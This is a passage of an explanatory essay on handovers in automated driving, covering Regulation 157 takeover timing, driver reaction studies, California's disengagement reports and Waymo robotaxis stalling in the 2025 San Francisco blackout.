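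The rule on unavailable drivers is stranger, because the car requests help from someone who probably can't give it. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, have confirmed otherwise within the last 30 seconds. If a driver falls asleep and gives no further sign, a warning starts after 30 seconds at the latest, a request follows within another 15, and the car may begin to stop 10 seconds after that. At 60 km/h, a car that takes the full 55 seconds travels more than 900 metres after the last sign. The car can drive well throughout, but it stops because it might need a driver later and would not have one.

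### From the request to a standstill

The request begins with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and the car's built-in screens stop showing anything unrelated to driving. Within four seconds the request must intensify and include a vibration. The car keeps driving during the request and may slow down, but it should not stop unless the situation requires it. If the driver has not taken over after 10 seconds, the car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

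The stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed in metres per second and a is the deceleration. At 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, a car decelerating at 4 m/s² needs 16.7²/8, or about 35 metres.

| Moment | Distance since the request at 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Latest escalation, 4 seconds | 67 m | 144 m |
| Earliest start of the manoeuvre, 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Standstill, braking at 4 m/s² | 201 m, after 14 seconds | 524 m, after 19 seconds |

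These figures assume that the car does not slow down during the first 10 seconds. For a planned event such as the end of its domain, a car travelling at 130 km/h has to request a takeover more than half a kilometre ahead to avoid passing that point.

The driver can't be the main protection against an obstacle on the road, because there is too little time to respond. A car approved for 60 km/h may have sensors that detect only 46 metres ahead, a distance it covers in less than three seconds. At 130 km/h, the car covers the required sensor range of 150 metres in just over four seconds. The regulation therefore requires the car to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, and to brake as hard as necessary if a collision is imminent. By the time the driver responds, the car should already have dealt with the danger, leaving the driver to get past the obstacle and continue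 the journey. This is a large improvement on the car described by Martens and van den Beukel, which hands back control because it can't brake hard enough.

The exception is a severe failure, in which the car may start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately, so the driver may not get the full 10 seconds to take over. Severe failures include very unlikely failures of essential parts, such as a control computer, and failures that would also hamper a human driver, such as a loss of power, a brake fault or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. The failure of one sensor counts as severe only if something else also makes driving unsafe. The maker must declare in advance which failures lead to an immediate stop. After such a failure the car may no longer meet the rest of the regulation, although it must still aim for a safe handover.

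Once a request has started, the car can't withdraw it. The request ends only when the driver switches the system off or the minimal risk manoeuvre begins. If the lane markings disappear under a patch of dirt and reappear two seconds later, the driver still has to take over. Like the latch in Rockwell's menu for plant controllers, this rule stops the system from switching back and forth, but it turns a brief disturbance into a complete handover. A driver who takes over can reactivate the system when the conditions allow. After a completed minimal risk manoeuvre, the driver has to restart the engine first, which gives drivers a good reason to respond in time.

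### How long drivers take

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on handovers in cars. They define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. In an earlier analysis of 520 cases, which they cite, the studies' mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds, but these reports came from test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so they are a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

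Much of the difference comes from urgency. In many experiments a collision is seconds away, so participants have to react quickly. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) measured how long people took when nothing dangerous was happening. In a simulator, 26 people drove on a motorway at 70 miles an hour and were asked to take over while either monitoring the car or reading a magazine. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds when only monitoring, with a median of 4.6, and between about 3 and 21 seconds when reading, with a median of 6.1. At 60 km/h, a car would cover nearly 430 metres during the slowest of these takeovers.

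The slowest drivers may have been able to respond faster. A driver who sees no danger can sensibly finish reading a sentence, put the magazine down and check the mirrors before taking over. Liang and colleagues report that people generally take longer when they have more time, and drive better afterwards. Takeover times measured under pressure therefore show how fast people can respond, but people may need longer to respond well.

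Drivers also take over more slowly in dense traffic. In one of the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation in light traffic raised the time only to 2.76 seconds. In another experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61. But the first experiment found no significant difference between age groups, so a designer can't simply give older drivers a fixed number of extra seconds.

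### Why the mean is a poor guide

Takeover times are usually right-skewed, meaning most drivers respond within a few seconds but a small number take much longer. The mean is a poor guide to how long those slower drivers take, and they are the ones the time limit matters for.

The older readers, for example, took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed data, a designer who allowed exactly the mean would leave about 42% of them without enough time. The limit would have to be about 7.8 seconds to cover 95% of them, and 10.3 seconds to cover 99%. With the regulation's minimum of 10 seconds, about one in 80 would still be too slow. This calculation covers one group in one experiment, and the exact shape of the tail is an assumption. The times of Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried drivers had a much longer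 tail.

For the one in 80, the outcome depends on what the car does when the 10 seconds end. Under the regulation, it makes a minimal risk manoeuvre, and the driver can still take over while the car is braking. If the car gave up control instead, a slow response could be fatal. Waiting longer before braking would mean fewer stopped cars, but only where the car can keep driving safely during the extra seconds.

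### Driving after the takeover

Timing in these experiments stops at the driver's first input, but the driver may not yet have stable control of the car. In a 2014 simulator study, *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to regain it. At 110 km/h, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time.

Time pressure makes this worse. Liang and colleagues report that short time limits produce fast takeovers but poor driving, because drivers tend to overreact. The pilot of AF 447 likewise took the controls almost at once and pulled the nose up. Response speed is therefore a bad measure of success. In the handover rule, a shorter time limit raises both h1 (the chance that the human mishandles a real problem) and h0 (the chance that the handover itself causes the loss).

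Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, examined the manoeuvre itself. Each participant in their simulator met two kinds of hazard, a moving pedestrian and a crash that blocked the road. Participants faced both kinds with no other task, during a conversation, and while holding information in memory. The researchers recorded the car's movements, heart rate, skin conductance and activity at the front of the brain. The kind of hazard had a larger effect on how people drove than the other tasks did. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, and crashes to faster and steadier ones.

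This is probably because a crashed car stays where it is, while a pedestrian may stop, turn back or start to run, so the driver has to keep revising the plan. If so, a camera pointed only at the driver misses much of what determines the outcome. The regulation's test of availability has this weakness, because blinking shows that the driver is awake but not whether they could make sense of a complicated junction of cones and lorries in 10 seconds.

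### Matching the request to the situation

Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long the particular driver will need to take over in the current situation, then add a buffer. If it predicts 6 seconds and the buffer is 3, it issues the request 9 seconds before the driver must be in control. They found that outcomes improve as the time available rises above the time the driver needs, then worsen when it becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who sees an empty road may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

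*Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) explored such adjustments in two simulator experiments with 37 and 29 participants. People typed text or searched for objects on a tablet while the car drove through towns and countryside. One experiment set the time limit at 4, 8 or 12 seconds. The other compared a warning in the driver's line of sight with one on a screen beside the steering wheel. The researchers measured reaction times, driving, eye movements, brain activity and participants' ratings of their workload.

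For harmless events in complicated surroundings, Gomaa and colleagues recommend a longer limit and a warning in the line of sight. For dangerous events in simple surroundings, they recommend a shorter limit, since a simple scene takes less time to understand, and a warning on the lower screen, since drivers absorbed in a tablet are not looking through the windscreen. The researchers derived these strategies from fixed conditions, so they would need a further trial in which a car chooses between them. Their participants took over by pressing a button on the steering wheel, which stopped the timer. Liang and colleagues excluded measures of this kind because the time people need to get their hands ready changes little between situations, while the time they need to understand the road changes a lot.

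A more basic limit on adaptive requests is that a car can't foresee every handover. It can choose when to announce a motorway exit, because the exit is on the map. It can't announce a broken sensor before the sensor breaks, and the regulation requires the request as soon as the car detects the fault. The car can then adapt only the form of the warning and how long beyond 10 seconds it keeps driving, so the cars that can drive longest on their own could give a slow driver the most time.

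Under the regulation, the request must escalate within four seconds, whether the motorway exit is 500 metres away or five kilometres. A maker that wants a gentler handover can display an earlier notice, such as "you will need to drive in three minutes", and make the formal request later. This would suit the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, who took their time when nothing was urgent.

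### A failed camera that a second sensor covers

Suppose a car's front camera fails at 100 km/h, but a second sensor covers the same area and the car still detects everything it needs to. Under the regulation, the car must immediately ask the driver to take over if a failure affects its ability to meet the requirements. If the maker can show that the second sensor alone is enough to meet them, the wording can be read as allowing the car to drive on without asking. The danger is that the second sensor, which now has no backup, also fails before the journey ends.

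If such a sensor fails once in 10,000 hours, and its failure would lead to a crash unless somebody intervened, the chance of this in the next ten minutes is about 1 in 60,000. With the earlier example values for the driver, h1 = 0.2 and h0 = 0.0001, and no weight given to the interruption, the car should hand over if the chance of failure exceeds 0.0001/0.8001, or about 1 in 8,000. The chance reaches that level after an hour and a quarter of driving on one sensor, so on a shorter journey an immediate handover would be more dangerous than continuing. The values are invented, but they show how even a very small risk from the handover itself can outweigh the loss of a backup.

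The result depends on the second failure being independent of the first. If the camera failed because of mud or heavy spray, the other sensor may soon fail too. Even a 5% chance of that would make continuing at full speed indefensible.

Slowing down is often better than continuing at the same speed or asking the driver to take over. Suppose the remaining sensor can detect objects only 60 metres ahead instead of 90. By the regulation's figures, 60 metres is enough for 80 km/h. The car can slow to that speed in the slow lane, which adds three minutes to a 20-kilometre journey. This is degraded operation, like the Airbus autopilot that stays on with fewer functions, and it also gives the driver more time to respond if a takeover request becomes necessary later. Slowing down stops being safe when the car becomes much slower than the traffic around it.

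Stopping in the lane suits a traffic jam, where everyone is moving slowly and a stationary car with its hazard lights on is mostly a nuisance. On a fast motorway at night, other drivers may hit it. The regulation therefore requires the car to stop in the place with the lowest achievable risk, such as a hard shoulder, and to change lanes to get there if it can. Stopping in a fast lane is justified when the car's sensors can no longer detect enough of the road for it to continue, even slowly, and the driver has not responded or can't respond in time.

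| Response | Better when |
|---|---|
| Ask the driver | The fault will outlast the car's safe range, the road ahead is simple, and there is plenty of time |
| Slow down and continue | The second sensor works, the fault is probably independent, and the lower speed fits the traffic |
| Stop in the lane | Continuing is unsafe, the driver can't take over in time, and the car can't reach a better place |

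The best plan for the failed camera combines these options. The car slows down, tells the driver what has happened without demanding an immediate takeover, and asks them to take over at the next convenient point. If the second sensor deteriorates, the car stops.

### Can these handovers be made safe?

Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, had employees try an early motorway system in 2013. According to John Krafcik, a former chief executive of Waymo, they used their phones, put on make-up and in one case fell asleep. The company concluded that people who had lost track of the road could not reliably take over, and it turned to cars that need no driver. Bainbridge made a similar argument about operators who only monitor.

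Defenders of Level 3 can reply that the employees were using a system that expected them to stay alert, whereas a Level 3 car is built for drivers who don't. It brakes for obstacles on its own, checks that the driver is awake, and stops if the driver doesn't respond. Level 2, the usual alternative in cars on sale, requires drivers to watch the road while the car handles nearly everything, which vigilance research suggests people do badly. On this view, giving drivers a clear request with 10 seconds' notice is more realistic than expecting them to pay constant attention.

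At root, the two sides disagree about whether the minimal risk manoeuvre can always bring the car to a safe stop. If it can, a missed takeover causes only delay and embarrassment, and the driver is there for convenience. But such a car already meets the main condition for Level 4, so its maker could let the driver sleep. If it can't, safety depends on the takeover, and the experiments give little reason to rely on a driver who has been reading.

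The evidence suggests that whether a handover can be made safe depends on what triggers it. A handover at a motorway exit can be, because the car can alert the driver minutes ahead and stop if necessary. Many other handovers are tolerable in slow traffic, where distances are short and a stationary car is less of a hazard. At 130 km/h, a driver who needs half a minute to regain stable control cannot take over in time after a severe failure, so the car has to handle the failure itself, whatever level of automation its maker claims. Handovers persist even without a driver, since driverless taxis may request help from remote staff.

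### The market and the newer UN rules

Honda offered the first approved Level 3 cars in 2021, 100 saloons for lease in Japan. Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany in 2022 with Drive Pilot, initially limited to 60 km/h and later to 95 km/h. BMW introduced its system in 2024. All three systems were limited to speeds well below the 130 km/h that the UN regulation had allowed since 2023.

Carmakers then began to pull back from Level 3. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Stellantis had shelved its Level 3 system before launch because of high costs, technical difficulties and doubts about demand. In January 2026, Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, citing weak demand and high costs. This left private buyers in Europe with few, if any, new Level 3 cars to choose from at the start of 2026. China had approved two models in December 2025, but only for trials by selected companies.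 General Motors, by contrast, has announced a system for 2028 that lets drivers look away from the road on motorways.

The stated reasons were commercial and did not include accidents during handovers. The narrow domains probably contributed to the weak demand, though, because buyers pay for extra sensors and computers that they can use only in slow traffic. Each limit on speed or weather also adds another situation in which the driver must take over.

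UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. The regulation typically applies to cars at Level 4 or above and was expected to take effect about a month later, according to electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum also amended around ninety existing vehicle regulations, partly to allow for cars without a steering wheel or pedals, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* reports.

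The new rules work differently from Regulation 157. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a maker has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that the rules rely more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring of cars in use than on fixed tests with a pass mark. A companion text for countries where makers certify their own cars, such as the United States, sets no numerical performance limits, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Each country still has to decide whether to adopt the companion text.

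The new framework also sets requirements for fallback strategies and for how the system interacts with its user, according to Inside Global Tech. If the framework were extended to cars that still hand over to a driver, and a safety case replaced fixed limits such as the 10-second wait, a manufacturer could give a driver who is reading in heavy traffic more time to take over than an alert driver on an empty road. The manufacturer could also argue for giving drivers less time than Regulation 157 does, and the authorities would have to judge whether its evidence covers the slowest drivers as well as the average one.

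## California's reports on test drivers taking over

From 2014 until this year, companies testing automated cars on California's public roads had to report when a car stopped driving itself or its test driver took over. They have filed more than 160,000 such records, according to *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025). A test driver has to watch the road at all times, unlike the driver of a Level 3 car, and can take over without being asked. The records therefore include both handovers that the automation started and takeovers that a person chose.

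### What counted as a disengagement

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the old definition of a disengagement. For a car with a test driver, it was a deactivation of the autonomous mode because a failure of the technology was detected or because safe operation required the driver to take manual control immediately. For a car without a driver, it was a deactivation required for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public. The reporting form recorded whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started the deactivation.

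Which takeovers a company reports depends partly on how it interprets the word "required". Suppose a test driver brakes because a cyclist is wobbling near the lane and the car has not slowed down. One company could report every such takeover because the driver judged it necessary at the time. Another could first simulate what the car would have done, and leave the event out if the simulated car passed the cyclist safely. Even the state's own documents differ. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the department's new rules, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

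Companies had to file once a year, and in 2021 the DMV suspended one company's testing permit for failing to do so (CollisionWeek, 2021). The reports excluded testing in simulation, on private roads and in other states, as well as systems below Level 3 and commercial services running under a deployment permit.

### The new rule

The California DMV announced on 28 April 2026 that it had adopted new regulations, which drop disengagement reports. Its *Order to Adopt* instead requires companies to report monthly on every case in which a test driver took over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably on a sustained basis, including one that only degrades its driving. The requirement begins 120 days after the regulations take effect. If they took effect on the day of the announcement, it began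 on 26 August 2026, and the reports for the first full month are due on 15 October.

Each report gives the time, the place and a cause, such as a software or hardware fault, the weather, road works or the actions of other road users. Companies must also report miles driven, crashes and hard braking. A separate measure covers driverless cars that get stuck in traffic.

The California DMV explains that disengagements often happened for discretionary or routine reasons and gave no meaningful insight into safety. It took this argument from the companies, which benefit from a smaller count, but the argument is reasonable because a figure that combines software crashes with takeovers by uneasy drivers measures neither. But precautionary takeovers, which probably include most of the unnecessary ones, will no longer appear in the data.

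The new rule still leaves room for interpretation. If the software works as designed but wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will wait at the kerb, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. But companies must report a failure "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they can't leave one out because a simulation showed a harmless outcome.

### Causes in the old reports

The published analyses use data from before 2025, so they describe older software. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) reviews several of them. In one, which used reports up to 2020, test drivers started 80% of disengagements, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution. In another, which used data up to 2019, disengagements started by the system became rarer as companies gained experience, while the rate of those started by drivers stayed high.

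The researchers attribute this to a lack of trust in the cars. But a system can't hand over control in response to a hazard it hasn't detected, so in some of these takeovers the system probably should have handed over but didn't, and an alert driver stepped in.

Ward analysed the reports for 2023, which contain 6,584 disengagements from 21 companies. Most companies reused their own stock phrases, so he found only 312 different descriptions. He used software to find words that tended to occur together, sorted the descriptions into eight groups, and named the groups by hand. In the largest group, with 3,566 reports (54%), the car departed from the safe behaviour people expected. In 1,926 of these, or 29% of all reports, the stated cause was an incorrect prediction that led to a poor plan for the car's movement.

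The other groups included late or faulty perception, sensor and tracking faults, software failures in bad weather, and trouble with turns and lane changes. Several groups overlap, so the analysis can't give separate shares for perception, planning and hardware. The stock phrases also distort the shares, because a company that files the same sentence a thousand times has more influence on them than ten companies that each file fifty careful descriptions.

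In October 2021, a software fault caused a false trigger in a Pony.ai test car. According to the California State Assembly, a diagnostic function in the company's test cars could mistake a harmless rounding error for a mismatch in the car's location. The automated driving system shut itself down, and within 2.5 seconds the car hit a road divider and a street sign. Continuing to drive would almost certainly have been safer.

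An early study of the reports up to January 2017 found one accident for every 178 disengagements. Disengagements without an accident may still have been necessary, because the takeover may have prevented one.

### Replaying the scene without the driver

Drivers often can't tell afterwards whether they needed to act. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), an interview study of people using Tesla's driver assistance, one driver recalled taking over to avoid a possible head-on collision. The driver thought the car would have corrected itself but had not wanted to wait and see.

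A company with a full recording can investigate further with counterfactual simulation. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that Waymo does this for every disengagement. Engineers start from the recorded movements of the car and everyone around it, up to the moment of the takeover. They then simulate the next few seconds with the software still driving and no input from the driver. The takeover counts as needed if the simulation produces a collision or a near miss.

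Suppose a test car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when another car, travelling at 7 m/s, moves into its lane 20 metres ahead. The test driver brakes at once and avoids any danger. In the replay, the software had predicted that the other car would stay in its own lane, so it takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s².

The gap closes at 15 − 7 = 8 m/s, so it shrinks by 12 metres before the braking starts, leaving 8 metres. It shrinks by another 8²/(2 × 5) = 6.4 metres while the test car brakes to the other car's speed, so the cars come no closer than 1.6 metres.

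Whether this is a near miss depends on the threshold. A common measure is the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. Here it is 1 second when the braking starts and falls to a minimum of 0.8 seconds. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) uses a similar measure to sort simulated encounters. It classes a minimum of 0.5 seconds or less as a near-crash, up to 1 second as high risk, and up to 2 seconds as risk. If the company uses these thresholds and counts only crashes and near-crashes, it will record this takeover as unneeded.

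Small changes in the assumptions give very different results:

| Replay | Closest approach | Shortest time to collision | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.6 m | 0.8 s | High risk |
| Software reacts a quarter of a second later | Contact at 2 m/s | 0 | Crash |
| Other car drives at 6 m/s | Contact at 4 m/s | 0 | Crash |
| Other car drives at 9 m/s | 7.4 m | 1.8 s | Risk |

### How far to trust a replay

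The other car's speed is the hardest thing to get right. The simplest method is to make that car follow a fixed path, as *Efficient Safety Testing* does. But in the recording, the test car behind the other driver was braking. If it had not braked, the other driver might have sped up, returned to the first lane or braked in alarm. A model of how people react is more realistic than a fixed path, but its prediction of what one particular driver would have done is still a guess.

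Short simulations limit the error. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020), which tests whether different software could have avoided a failure, restarts its simulations only shortly before the failure, because an earlier start could change the whole course of events. However, a short simulation can miss later consequences, such as when a car passes a three-second test by stopping across a railway line to avoid a collision.

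The company also judges its own system. It chooses the reaction model, the length of the replay and the threshold for a near miss. In the example, raising that threshold from 0.5 seconds to 1 second would turn an unneeded takeover into a needed one. Waymo's engineers have a reason to make the replays realistic, because the company uses them to find and fix faults. But Waymo also uses the combined results to measure how well its cars perform on the road, so it has an interest in favorable results.

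Outsiders have had little chance to check these reports. Researchers who tried to build virtual test scenarios from the reports up to 2022 found that many lacked enough information to reconstruct the scene. Under the new rule, the DMV can ask for up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before a system failure, which would help it run its own replay.

Even an accurate replay with a harmless ending does not show that the risk was acceptable. Suppose engineers replay the scene 100 times, varying the other driver's behavior slightly, and five replays end in a crash. The chance of failure, p in the rule for handing over, is then 5%. With the earlier example values and a loss of 1,000,000, a handover is worthwhile above about 0.02%, so the driver was right to take over. A single replay would probably have led to the opposite conclusion. Engineers should therefore judge a takeover by the share of plausible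 replays that end badly and how serious those outcomes are.

### What happened when 40 drivers took over

The comparison should also include the risk that the human creates by taking over. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019), a study for the Mineta Transportation Institute in California, measured this risk in a simulator. Forty people rode in an automated car on a motorway-like track at 55 or 65 miles an hour. When the automation failed, a sound and an icon signalled them to take over, and they had to steer through an S-shaped curve.

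In 69% of cases the car left its lane unintentionally. On average, it drifted up to 3 feet from the centre of the lane at 55 miles an hour and up to 6.5 feet at 65. A car 6 feet wide in the centre of a standard 12-foot lane has 3 feet to spare on each side, so a drift of 6.5 feet would put it 3.5 feet over the line.

The drivers did not realize how badly they had done. All but one described the takeover as successful. After taking control, 78% first accelerated and steered instead of braking, and about a third of those later remembered braking. Half of the participants said they had not seen the icon. These results are a reason for caution about any report that relies on a test driver's memory.

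The oldest group, aged 55 and over, kept closest to the lane, and drivers did not get steadily worse the longer the automation had been driving. These comparisons are weak because the researchers varied speed, age group and the point of failure, with only a few of the 40 participants in each combination. They call the results preliminary. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) notes that most simulator studies of takeovers were also small, with fewer than 100 participants.

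Favaro and colleagues suggest a lower speed limit for automated cars that rely on a human as backup. Trained test drivers would probably do better than these participants. But if cars often leave their lane when a driver takes over on a curve, h0 (the chance that the handover itself causes the loss) is not negligible. A precautionary takeover there can then be more dangerous than letting the car continue.

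### What a low count can mean

Journalists and campaigners usually turned the reports into miles per disengagement. For 2019, Claims Journal (2020) gave 13,219 miles for Waymo and 12,221 for Cruise, and noted that the companies questioned the value of the data. In 2023, test cars drove 5.8 million miles with a safety driver, according to The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). That is roughly 880 miles for each of Ward's 6,584 reports.

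A high figure can result from good software or from easier routes, and it is not obvious which routes are easier. A study of the reports up to November 2018 found that cars were less likely to disengage on city streets than on freeways, although streets look more complicated to a human driver.

The instructions a company gives its test drivers can matter just as much. Suppose two companies drive identical cars for 100,000 miles on the same roads, and each car would crash five times if nobody intervened. The first company tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt. They take over 100 times and prevent all five crashes. The second tells its drivers to wait until they are sure. They take over ten times, prevent four crashes and are too late for the fifth. The first company reports 1,000 miles per disengagement and the second reports 10,000, so the second looks ten times better even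 though it had the only crash. Its takeovers also have a higher precision, 40% compared with 5%.

Publishing the figure therefore rewards companies for telling drivers to wait. The California DMV has warned against using the reports to compare companies, most recently in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), but people have done so anyway. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog pointed out that Nuro's average had fallen from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Worse software could explain this, but so could harder routes or more cautious drivers. A company can also avoid the count. Tesla had no disengagements to report because it recorded no autonomous test miles in California for the sixth year running (Goytia, *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*, 2026).

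To count unnecessary handovers, a regulator would need more information about each takeover and about the driving in between:

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Who started the takeover, and why, noted at the time | Separates system faults from a driver's caution |
| Sensor data and the software's planned path | Shows what the car knew and was about to do |
| Results of many replays, checked by an outsider | Estimates the chance and severity of a crash without the driver |
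| How the car moved after the takeover | Reveals any danger that the human added |
| Whether the car could have slowed down or stopped by itself | Compares the human with the best fallback |
| Miles by road type and weather, and the drivers' instructions | Allows fair comparisons between companies |
| Crashes and close calls in which nobody took over | Reveals missed handovers |

California's new reports on hard braking may supply part of the last item. A company must report when a car in autonomous mode brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more. The report must name the object that made the car brake and give its distance. If the software in the worked example had braked slightly harder on such a road, the incident would have appeared in the state's data even if the test driver had never touched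 the controls.

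## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

A driverless taxi has no test driver, but its software can still hand a decision to a human. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars could cross the affected junctions on their own, but they sometimes stopped and sent remote staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars waited at junctions until the company suspended its service.

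### How remote assistance works

Waymo calls this help remote assistance. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the agents who provide it do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. When the driving software needs information, it sends an agent a question and can follow or reject the answer. The software controls the steering and brakes throughout, so only a decision passes to the human.

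A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and about 250 if the centre is abroad. These delays hardly matter when the car is stopped, but the wait for a free agent can matter much more.

Other companies also use remote staff. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, for details. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, records that Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. None of the seven companies would disclose how often their staff help, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the requests needed a human.

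### The evening of 20 December

Waymo (2026) describes the blackout in a filing of 30 January to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, but Waymo reports that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 pm it began returning cars to their depots because some of its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm, then parked the cars or called them back. It resumed service in most areas the next day.

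City officials described a worse evening at a hearing on 2 March 2026. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, said problems with the cars began "almost immediately", The Voice of San Francisco reported. She may have been referring to nightfall, in which case the two accounts agree. Her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes.

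At least three cars hindered emergency services, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's filing had mentioned only two cases in which first responders had to move a car. In their own filing to the CPUC, published by SFMTA, the San Francisco agencies said they could not give a comprehensive view of the effect on emergency response.

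### What the 1,593 stops include

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area, and the company logged 1,593 "stoppage events" there. The CPUC defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* expanded the reporting of such stops.

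Some accounts reported the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), for example, refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area. The cars stopped about twice each, on average.

Waymo writes that, besides stops at dark traffic lights, the total may include stops caused by congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour, or ordinary situations such as waiting behind a stationary vehicle. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the other cases, which numbered 63 by SFCTA's count and 62 by Waymo's.

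The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals the same day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Even if all 1,593 stops had been at dark signals, more than three quarters of the crossings would have involved no stop of two minutes or longer. But since each stop lasted at least two minutes, the cars stood still for at least 53 hours in total. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

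### Why a cheap check fails for a fleet

Sharing agents among many cars works well as long as the cars' problems are unrelated. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can handle 140 a minute. If the cars independently send an average of 100 requests a minute, the standard deviation is about 10, the square root of 100. Requests exceed 140 in only about one minute in 15,000, or once in ten days, and the agents quickly catch up.

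In a blackout, the problems are no longer unrelated. One failed substation makes all the cars in the area ask at the same time, much as one common-cause failure can disable several sensors in a process plant. If requests rise to 160 a minute, 20 more arrive each minute than the agents can clear:

| Time since the overload began | Requests waiting | Delay for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 100 | 43 seconds |
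| 14 minutes | 280 | 2 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 600 | 4.3 minutes |
| 55 minutes | 1,100 | 7.9 minutes |

Nothing would count as a stoppage event for roughly the first 15 minutes, although the queue was growing throughout. The calculation fails in the last row, which covers 5 pm to 5:55 pm, because Waymo had only 829 cars in the area. A waiting car doesn't reach another junction, so it sends no new requests. The queue therefore eventually stops growing, but by then much of the fleet has stopped.

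The 30 seconds in this example is an assumption, and the staffing figure may not apply to the blackout. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide on 17 February 2026, two months after the blackout, including a team that deals with collisions and emergency services. These agents served about 3,000 cars in several cities.

Waymo's other figures suggest that the agents actually cleared fewer than 140 requests a minute. If the cars had crossed all 7,000 dark signals in one hour and sent one request at each, they would have sent about 117 a minute, which the agents in the example could handle. Perhaps fewer agents were free, each answer took longer, or gridlock led to many further requests.

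The system for assigning requests may also have been at fault. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith says he has seen inadequate systems of this kind across the industry. He adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which requests were answered may have mattered. If one car is blocking another, answering the blocked car first gets neither moving. One resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the junction outside his home.

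### When asking costs more than it saves

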